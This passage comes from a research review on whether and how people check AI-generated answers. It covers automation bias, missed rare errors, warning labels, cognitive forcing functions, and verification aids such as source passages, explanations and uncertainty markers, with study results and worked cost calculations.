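The mazes had low stakes, and the highlighted route always exposed the AI's mistake, which a language model's explanation may not do. But later research on AI-generated information points the same way. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviewed studies of features meant to make people scrutinise answers, and found that the effects were more reliable for features that make checking easier, such as sources. Explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

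### What happens when the AI makes fewer mistakes?

As an AI improves, each check becomes less likely to find anything, so people have less reason to make it. In this example, a check reveals 80% of errors and people choose at random which outputs to check:

| | Less reliable AI | More reliable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are wrong | 10% | 2% |
| Outputs that people check | 50% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs that people catch | 40% | 4% |
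| Outputs with an uncaught error | 6% | 1.9% |

Uncaught errors fall by about two-thirds, even though people check far less and save most of the time they used to spend on checking. But people now catch only one error in 25. If each uncaught error does more than about three times as much damage as before, the total damage goes up.

People in experiments seem to adjust to an AI's quality. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021) compared people who chose labels with help from a weaker or a stronger AI. Those with the stronger AI accepted its top suggestion more often (64% of the time, versus 45%) and looked beyond its suggestions less often. The two groups were about equally accurate (78% and 79%).

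A better AI may make the final decisions worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each for a software engineering job. The recruiters judged the applicants' mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua had test scores to compare their judgments against. He randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations and told the recruiters what kind of AI they had. Recruiters with a better AI put in less effort, spent less time on the CVs and judged the applicants less accurately than those with a weaker one. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, who could improve on a weak AI's advice when they made the effort.

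In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, skipping a check can be rational. A recruiter can always find the right answer by working for it, but will do so only when the AI's advice leaves enough doubt. Suppose the recruiter thinks the work is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. If the AI's advice makes a candidate 80% likely to be good, the work would add 20 points, so the recruiter does it. At 95%, it would add only 5, so the recruiter accepts the advice. A better AI leaves more candidates in the second group, where 5% of decisions will be wrong. The recruiter is still better off, because the saved effort is worth more to them than the lost accuracy, but an employer who cares only about choosing the right people is not.

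### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People who do check are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half of the bags contained one, and about 40% when only 2% did. In the rule above, the drop in p lowered q from about 0.8 to 0.6.

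Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. During that time, about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 images in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The two settings differed in other ways, but radiologists would probably take more care when they believed the patients were real.

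*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were no worse at telling them from other items, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. This increase in the evidence they needed may be smaller than the published results suggest, since smaller studies tended to find larger effects. The increase was larger when researchers told people after each attempt whether they were right. AI users seldom get such prompt feedback, so the rarity of errors may affect them less.

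In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues asked participants to decide whether each of 120 images contained a perfect letter T among similar shapes, and gave them no feedback. A simulated AI drew a box around any T it found. Its accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%, so the best version made only about six errors. Participants were less likely to notice errors when the AI was very accurate. They were also much worse at spotting a T that the AI had missed than a box around the wrong shape. If this carries over to text, readers will find it harder to notice what an AI summary leaves out than a false statement in it.

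### Errors that look right

Users rarely know an AI's error rate, so many judge its answers by how they look. One person surveyed by Ryser and colleagues said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." Professionals do something similar. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 analysts who checked AI-generated data analyses. They first looked at what the tool had done. When something looked off, they turned to whether the results made sense.

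Judging by appearance whether an answer needs checking fails when wrong answers look as good as right ones, as a language model's often do. Suppose an error would waste five hours and a check would reveal it 80% of the time. If the real chance of an error is 5%, the check is worth making as long as it takes less than 12 minutes. If a polished answer makes the chance seem like 1%, that limit seems to be 2.4 minutes, and the reader skips a five-minute check that was worth making.

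There is less direct evidence on why people skip easy checks than one might expect. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

### Time pressure and trust in the tool

A five-minute check is harder to justify when a deadline is ten minutes away, because it takes time from something urgent. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people may accept an AI's output without verifying it when a task demands more time or attention than they have. Research cited by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* suggests that people tend to rely on AI more for hard and unpredictable tasks, even when it is less accurate at them, and that they check less when they are rushed or overloaded.

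Confidence also matters. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI. Those more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities reported more. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* summarises the survey as also finding that AI shifts people's effort from producing work to verifying and integrating the AI's output. The survey relied on self-reports, and critical thinking covers more than checking. It also can't show whether trust makes people think less or whether people trust AI more for tasks that need little thought.

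Checking an answer is easier for people who know the subject, because they may know where to look and which claims are doubtful. The people who most need to check may therefore find it hardest. Ryser and colleagues found that in most cases where people didn't verify an answer, it seemed to be because they lacked the necessary knowledge.

### When someone else bears the loss

People who decide whether to check don't always bear the consequences of the errors they miss. Suppose a consultant's report has a 5% chance of containing an error, and a check would catch that error 80% of the time. If a missed error would make the consultant lose one hour and the client ten, the check prevents an average loss of 2.4 minutes for the consultant but about 26 minutes for the two of them combined. A consultant who considers only their own time will skip a five-minute check even though it would save time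 overall.

Huang and colleagues modeled this conflict mathematically. A worker decides whether to delegate a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. The worker has less to lose from failure than the employer does. In one example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer. The worker's best choice can then be to delegate the task with little or no checking, even when this leaves the employer worse off than before AI. Small differences in checking ability can make workers switch abruptly from doing the task themselves to delegating it. In some cases, a more accurate AI makes the employer worse off because the worker delegates too much. They assume that workers are rational and judge the AI's accuracy correctly, so better information alone wouldn't solve the problem.

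The loss can also be spread over many people. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author prepares a scientific paper once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to do the work again. If an author skips a five-minute check and 200 readers each do it instead, they spend almost 17 hours in total. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that skimming a code change is rational when the consequences of a missed fault feel remote, even for a reviewer who means to be careful.

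### How far can skipping be justified?

Some researchers think people are too quick to call unchecked AI use a mistake. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) argues that to judge whether people rely too much on a system, one must first work out how much checking would be best. In its example, an AI inspects chocolate bars and may miss one faulty bar in several hundred. Finding that bar could take more effort than it is worth. The paper also cites evidence that people often make an automated system's results worse when they try to improve them, and that they tend to favour accuracy over speed even when the rewards favour speed. This is a good argument for skipping many everyday checks, but it depends on knowing roughly how often the AI is wrong.

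People who don't check an AI's answers have trouble learning how often it is wrong. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) assumes this in its simulation, where users learn the truth about an AI only when they verify its answers, and otherwise get an overly optimistic impression. Even people who check need many examples. Someone who has checked ten answers and found no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 26%. A reader would need 352 error-free drafts in a row to show, with the same confidence, that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold in Lijo's example.

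Trusting an AI too much also wastes more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, a reader who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does loses up to 33.5 minutes per draft, including later repairs. One who thinks it makes ten times as many loses only about seven minutes, through unnecessary checking. People who are unsure how reliable an AI is should therefore check somewhat more than their best guess warrants.

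The simple rule also undervalues checks when errors are related. If an AI has copied a faulty formula into 200 rows of a spreadsheet, checking one row can expose all 200 errors. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that when many organisations use the same AI system, a shared fault can cause widespread disruption. Each organisation may reasonably decide that a check isn't worth its time, even though the combined benefit to all of them would be large.

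Adding more reviewers may not help if they all tend to make the same mistakes. Three reviewers who each miss 30% of errors will all miss the same error only 2.7% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but they could still miss 30% together if they overlook the same things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested this by combining the judgments of up to seven people who had labelled the same images. This usually reduced errors, but it didn't reduce the share of targets missed in a test where only 10% of the images contained one. Individuals missed more than half of those targets, so the majority usually missed them too.

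## Do warnings, added friction and forced reflection make people check?

General warnings that AI makes mistakes seem to have little effect on how people use its answers. Designs that make people stop and think before they accept advice prevent some mistakes, but people tend to like them less and may also reject correct advice more often. Few experiments have recorded whether any of these measures makes people look at a source.

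### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

In their US survey, Kelley and colleagues showed people sample notices like those that appear beside AI answers and asked them to highlight the words they found helpful or unhelpful. People responded poorly to phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred instructions such as "Double-check for accuracy". Some wanted to know how to double-check. One complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI" and asked for quick, easy methods. Kelley and colleagues advise companies against repeating vague warnings, since most people already know that AI makes mistakes, although new users may need the reminder.

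These preferences don't show which notices work. People also liked being told that AI is constantly improving, which doesn't help them find an error and might even reassure them.

The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it examined. It describes an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT to make diagnoses. The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no significant difference to whether they took its advice. In a study by Spearing and colleagues, a measure that drew attention to where information came from made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of AI-written misinformation.

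People may also change their opinion of an AI without changing how they respond to it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to be sycophantic (to flatter users and agree with them). Some saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no clear effect. Banners that warned of sycophancy made people rate the chatbot as less objective, but did little to reduce the influence of its advice.

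### Warnings about particular risks

A warning may work better if it tells people where errors are likely. The same review describes research by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of the situations where an AI tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Similarly, the students in Skitka's flight simulator followed fewer wrong instructions after learning which mistakes people typically make with automated aids.

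In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti and colleagues had people choose between cars using an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong information. When the tool highlighted an answer as low in confidence, people were much more likely to look for further information. This is better evidence about checking than a change in trust would be. But highlighting helps only if it marks the answers that are wrong, and the paper leaves open how best to identify them.

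*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were less persuaded by a chatbot when they were warned that it intended to persuade them. But some participants missed or misremembered the messages they were shown. About 79% of those who received the warning recalled it correctly. In the group that saw no label, 29.5% said they had seen one identifying the chatbot as AI. Nearly everyone in that group already knew they were talking to an AI, so some may have assumed there was a label.

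### A reminder to verify

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a reminder with two stronger measures. They gave 400 US adults two difficult logic questions from the LSAT (the US law school admission test) and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. People answered each question alone, then saw advice from ChatGPT and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time.

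One group saw the advice as ChatGPT had written it. The second saw the advice followed by a reminder that began "Remember to verify this information". The third saw the advice with highlights on words the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer, so they had to work out what the AI was recommending.

The results below are for the logic questions, and include only cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first answer.

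| Form of the advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56% | 66% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 71% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| Without the final answer | 37% | 58% |

Only the reminder significantly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, but the result only just passed the usual statistical threshold and was one of many comparisons. The reminder also didn't significantly raise the share of correct final answers. In the jar task, people who saw the reminder moved less towards the AI's estimate, but they weren't clearly better at telling good estimates from bad ones.

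The other two measures seemed to make people more sceptical of all advice. Their effect on right advice could be due to chance, but if it is real, their value depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14. If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, highlighting is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong in more than 44% of the cases where it disagrees with the user (14 ÷ (14 + 18)). For advice without the final answer, the threshold is about 30%. An experiment in which half of the advice is wrong can therefore make a measure look better than it would be with a more accurate AI.

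Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so people who saw the reminder could think again but couldn't verify the advice in the way the reminder suggested. The experiment therefore can't show whether such a reminder makes people check more often.

### From medical diagnosis to AI advice

Cognitive forcing functions go further than reminders by changing what a person must do before deciding. The idea comes from medicine, where Pat Croskerry described "cognitive forcing strategies" in 2003. Many wrong diagnoses come from biased reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge, so teaching doctors more facts may not prevent them. A hospital may instead require doctors to complete a checklist, pause, or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

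Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this idea to AI advice. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. People chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how each would affect carbohydrates and flavour. It identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in the picture.

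There were three forcing functions:

- People made their own choice first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to request it.

In two comparison designs, people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. One of these designs also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. Another group had no AI. Each participant used two designs and answered 13 questions with each, including one practice question. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online.

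| Result | Advice shown immediately | Forcing function | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its choice of ingredient to remove | 64% | 48% | – |
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| AI wrong: both choices right | 3% | 9% | 18% |
| All questions: removed the right ingredient | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| All questions: both choices right | 35% | 33% | 17% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance on the AI when people chose which ingredient to remove, but they still did much worse on these questions than people without AI. About half of the people who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion had probably chosen the right ingredient at first, so many of them must have abandoned it when they saw the suggestion. The effects of the three forcing functions didn't differ significantly. Earlier research that Buçinca and colleagues cite also found that people made better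 decisions when they answered before seeing a recommendation, and that delaying the recommendation could help.

Forcing functions didn't improve accuracy over all the questions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, and the gain on those questions should have raised the overall share of right ingredients by almost five percentage points. It rose by only one. A rough calculation suggests that people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues didn't report this comparison, and the drop may be due to chance, but it would explain why people caught more errors without doing better overall.

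The participants may also have been more attentive than ordinary users. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited because, on more than 55% of the questions, they had chosen to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. This is a reasonable way to remove people who aren't trying, but it leaves little evidence about how forcing functions affect people who click through without paying attention.

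### Do people dislike the designs that help them?

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the direct comparisons only partly support this. People rated forcing functions as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less with forcing functions and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but these differences could be due to chance.

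The stronger evidence is that people who trusted and liked the system less made better choices when the AI was wrong. Some of this correlation may reflect differences between people, since someone who trusts an AI more is likely to follow it more often whatever the design.

Forcing functions seemed to help most among people with a high "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought. In the half of the sample that scored higher, forcing functions reduced the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the other half, the share fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. But both halves became much better at finding the right ingredient, so the difference in benefit may be small. The higher-scoring half also trusted and liked forcing functions less than immediate advice, while the other half showed no such preference.

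Other experiments have found a similar gap between what people like and what helps them. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people rated the advice less helpful when any of the three measures was added. Highlighting uncertain words also made the advice seem less accurate.

### Later tests of forced reflection

Another way to make people think is to leave out part of the AI's explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong and colleagues gave people AI suggestions with a full explanation, a partial one, or none. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

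Partial explanations did not beat full ones, which is a problem for the idea that withholding information makes people more careful by forcing them to think. The benefit may have come from the information that remained. As in the nutrition experiment, people with a high need for cognition gained more, although here they gained from explanations in general.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forced reflection on longer work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if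 it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

People prompted to look for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. They accepted significantly fewer than people prompted to consider what might go wrong, but not significantly fewer than people given no prompt. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of correctly judging whether the AI's work contained an error were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt. The experiment therefore isn't good evidence that the prompt helps.

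People rated the combination of both prompts most helpful, although it didn't significantly reduce overreliance. A company that chose between these designs by asking users would probably have picked the combination, which took more mental effort than the assumptions prompt without clearly helping people catch more errors.

The comparison groups in these later experiments were already thinking more than many everyday users do. Bo and colleagues made everyone answer alone before seeing the advice, which is itself a forcing function. Ghosh and colleagues asked everyone for written feedback on the AI's work and offered a bonus if it was good. Extra prompts to think might have a larger effect on someone who would otherwise paste the answer in immediately.

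### More thought or more checking?

Most research in this area records what people decided, not how they reached the decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists 18 studies and classifies all of them as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification. Someone who rejects a wrong answer may have looked at the evidence, remembered the right answer, or distrusted the AI.

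In the nutrition experiment, people could compare the AI's suggestion with the picture of the meal, but nobody recorded whether they did. They also had no independent source for the carbohydrate content of each ingredient. Forcing functions may therefore have helped people use what they already knew. Prior knowledge would be less useful against a fabricated citation, because someone who has never heard of a court case can't tell by thinking harder whether it exists.

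Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest another reason for the result. The forcing functions may have made the task harder, so that the AI's explanation was more worth reading, as it was in their largest mazes. But participants rated the task about equally difficult with forcing functions and with immediate advice, so there is little support for this.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises the information that forcing functions give people. These designs delay the AI's recommendation to make people think, but the explanation still covers only the option the AI chose. Someone who wants to check that choice also needs evidence about the alternatives.

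Ghosh and colleagues found some signs of actual checking when they interviewed 12 other people as they worked. Both kinds of prompt often led participants to return to the source material, including people who had barely looked at it before. Some also read steps in the plan that they had skipped. However, the participants were explaining their thoughts to a researcher and did the same tasks several times. In a workplace, people might answer the prompt without opening the source.

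### What friction costs

A short delay adds up when it applies to every answer. Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time and a 30-second wait reduces the share of wrong answers that people accept by 16 percentage points, the average effect of the forcing functions on the choice of ingredient to remove. Over 100 answers, the wait would prevent 0.8 mistakes and take 50 minutes, or about an hour per mistake prevented. That may be reasonable for a prescription, but not for a restaurant recommendation. People could do something else while they wait, but then they might not think about the answer.

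Other forcing functions take time too. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, some people saw the AI's estimate of a jar's contents, while others had to work it out. Relative to the time they had spent on their own first answer, those who had to work it out spent almost twice as long on the advice. Only 67% of them moved at all towards a helpful estimate, compared with 91% of those who saw the number, and some seem to have decided that the advice wasn't worth the effort.

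These experiments were also too short to show whether the effects last. Half the participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment finished within ten minutes, the nutrition experiment took 15 minutes on average, and the writing tasks took about an hour. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears on every answer, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) predicts that users will dismiss warnings as they do cookie banners. Neither tested this, but permission prompts in coding agents show how friction can lose its effect, since many users approve them almost automatically or turn them off.

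Customers can avoid a forcing function by switching to another product, which participants in an experiment can't do. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva argues that consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort improves their decisions. He thinks professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may be more willing to accept the effort.

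Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Suppose the system in the example above could pick out 10 of the 100 answers that together contained half of the errors. Delaying only those 10 would prevent 0.4 mistakes and take five minutes, or about 12 minutes for each mistake prevented. The system would have to predict which of its answers are likely to be wrong and which users are likely to accept them. According to Communications of the ACM, Buçinca's group has built a system that asks people test questions to estimate how much they will rely on the AI, and intervenes more with those who rely on it heavily.

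## Which verification aids help people catch errors?

People catch more errors when a tool shows them short passages from the source than when it shows them an AI's explanation of its answer. Explanations save more time, but they make people accept more wrong answers. Marks that show where an AI is uncertain can lead people to check wrong answers more often than right ones, but they haven't clearly made people's final answers more accurate.

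### Passages from the source or an explanation from an AI?

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of Australia's CSIRO research agency, compared three ways of checking facts that an AI had extracted from a document. Each of the 162 US participants judged 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found, and on average 30% of them were wrong.

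One group had the full article as a PDF. Another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. The third had an explanation written by a language model.

| Aid | Time per answer | Correct judgments | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
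| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 41% | 98% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people with explanations accepted nearly every right answer and most of the wrong ones. They caught significantly fewer errors than either other group. They also trusted the AI more, although they rated the explanations as no more trustworthy than the other groups rated the article or the passages.

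This was a harsh test of explanations because Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. They told participants, however, that a second AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model asked for an honest assessment would probably have exposed more errors.

Passages caused more false alarms. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are wrong and the rates in the table still hold. People with passages would catch four of the five errors but also reject 15 correct answers. If they looked up every rejected answer in the full article, they would need about 70 minutes, compared with 76 if they had used the article from the start. With explanations, they would need about 45 minutes but would catch two of the errors.

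The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than people with explanations, probably because a short explanation can leave out something they need. The analysis excluded people who hardly opened their aid, so these figures measure how well a check works once someone makes it.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference at Google DeepMind. The researchers asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and tested nine forms of help from an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a judgment. People without help were right 69% of the time on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident.

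People who saw only the search results and selected quotations were right 73% of the time. They did better than people without help on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly (79% versus 71%) and no worse on sentences it had misjudged (64% versus 62%). People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and judgment got 84% to 86% right when it was correct, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Overall, they were no more accurate than people without help.

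*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested another aid, explanations that argue both for and against a claim. According to Jain and colleagues, such explanations make people less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject right advice.

### When does an explanation help people check?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The paper compares this to mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to confirm. For example, it can take a very long time to find a way to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can confirm a solution by looking at each connection once. The highlighted routes in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly made answers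 quick to confirm.

Most explanations don't let people check an AI's answer without doing the task themselves. Suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, so the user still has to read the whole review. By contrast, if an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the user can confirm the answer from that sentence alone.

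Even in a maze, a highlighted route isn't always enough to verify an AI's answer. If the AI names the nearest of three exits and draws a route to it, the drawing shows only that the exit can be reached. To confirm that it is the nearest, a person has to compare the shortest routes to all three exits.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experimental tasks to see whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. The pair also did better in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three the AI's answer and confidence score were enough without an explanation. This is weaker evidence than a prediction made before the results were known, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

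The experiment with the fictional AI system Theta, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, also suggests that explanations help when they contain something a reader can check. Without links, explanations raised agreement with Theta's right answers from 67% to 78%, but also with its wrong answers from 78% to 83%. However, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

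When a wrong answer came with an explanation that contradicted itself and disproved the answer, people still agreed with the answer 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions affected only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

Adding an explanation to an answer with links helped people when Theta was right but hurt them when it was wrong. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 32% of the time with links alone and 23% with links and an explanation. When Theta was right, the figures were 73% and 80%. At these rates, links alone would produce more right answers overall only if the AI were wrong more than about 44% of the time. If the AI is wrong less often than that, adding explanations could raise people's overall accuracy even though they would catch fewer of its errors.

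### Do people read evidence placed beside the answer?

People in the Theta experiment left most of the links unopened. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence in the same window as the answer. Their 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and two documents that opened with a click. All but three participants opened at least one document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim.

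The task probably encouraged this, because participants had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and the researchers had told them that the evidence was reasonably reliable. No group had to follow links to outside websites, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from where the evidence was.

Explanations reduced the amount of evidence people read. Among participants who saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw a written explanation. But explanations didn't clearly change how often people used wrong verdicts, which was 36% of the time overall. This may be because nearly everyone still opened at least one document for each claim. Participants could also easily avoid a wrong verdict by choosing to do more research, which they did for 27% of the correct verdicts too.

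### Do marks of uncertainty lead people to the wrong answers?

A tool can also show people which answers most need checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of doing this with 192 US adults, nearly all graduates. Participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI, which was wrong on half the questions. They could open links in the AI's answer or search Google in a panel beside it.

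One group saw a single bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. A third saw words shaded red according to the model's uncertainty when generating them. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

People who saw the diagram searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. People who saw the bar also reported searching the web more often when the answer was wrong. Neither the shaded words nor the plain answers led to a clear difference. The shaded words may have failed because a model can have low confidence in its choice between two synonyms but high confidence in the fact, or high confidence in its wording when the fact is wrong.

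Targeting searches this way saves work. If 10 of 100 answers were wrong, a person searching at the rates seen with the diagram would make about 18 searches and check three or four of the wrong answers. Someone who chose answers at random would need about 34 searches to check that many wrong ones.

None of the displays improved accuracy in the experiment. People who saw no uncertainty information searched for 34% of all answers, so those with the diagram mainly skipped searches on right answers. They also opened links for fewer answers (32% versus 56%), but they didn't finish faster. They accepted about 52% of the wrong answers, the same share as people without a display. The questions were so hard that searching often didn't help, and one participant who reported checking carefully got only half of them right.

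People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw plain answers (73% versus 67%). In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, by contrast, highlighting uncertain words seemed to make people more sceptical. The tasks and displays were different, but together the two results give little reason to expect word-level marks to reduce overreliance.

Marks can save more effort if they are used to choose which answers people check. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured how often the runs agreed. They then gave people only the 280 sentences on which at most 62% of the runs agreed. These were 15% of the sentences but contained almost half of the fact-checker's errors. Several people voted on each one with the help of the selected quotations, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 91.3%. The gain may be somewhat smaller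 in practice, because the researchers chose a cut-off that worked well on these same sentences.

### What happens when the aid is wrong?

A wrong confidence label can make a wrong answer seem more accurate. In their large experiment with example chatbot conversations, Warren and colleagues sometimes labelled wrong answers as high confidence and right answers as low confidence. One wrong answer recommended a starting dose of 500 mg for a blood pressure drug when the correct dose was 100 mg. Across all the topics, people rated answers labelled high confidence about 0.15 points more accurate on a five-point scale than those labelled low confidence. They also rated right answers about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones, so the label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

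In one experiment, labels such as "high confidence" and icons showing sources led to slightly more trust than percentages did, but in many comparisons trust didn't differ clearly between answers with a mark and answers without one. There was no sign that a high-confidence mark influenced people less when the answer was wrong. Participants saw only a screenshot, so the experiment couldn't measure whether any of the marks made them check.

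The eight people interviewed also interpreted confidence percentages differently. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Someone who reads a score of 85% this way will skip the check even though the score implies a 15% chance of error.

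When some text is marked, people may check the unmarked text less. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't record which parts of an answer people checked, so their study doesn't test this directly. But people with the diagram did less outside checking overall, and some seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for it. Twelve of the 48 people in that group gave reasons for not verifying the answers, compared with four or five in each group with a different display.

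Whether this does harm depends on how much people would otherwise check. Suppose a summary makes 20 claims, two of them wrong, and the software marks three claims, including one of the wrong ones. A reader who checks only the marked claims examines one error. That is an improvement for a hurried reader who would have checked four claims at random and examined 0.4 errors on average, but a loss for a careful reader who would have checked all 20 and examined both. In the sentences that Jain and colleagues tested, about three-quarters of the errors left at the end were in sentences the fact-checker had been confident about, which nobody reviewed.

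Aids can also become less useful as people improve. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of people after more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. The quotations no longer helped with the low-confidence sentences, and showing the fact-checker's full reasoning, judgment and confidence made people less accurate than they were with no help.

Even the evidence people are given can mislead them. In the fact-checking experiment that showed documents in the same window, Warren and colleagues deliberately left out the sources' names. Some participants then judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics, which a false document can also contain.

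### What do the helpful aids have in common?

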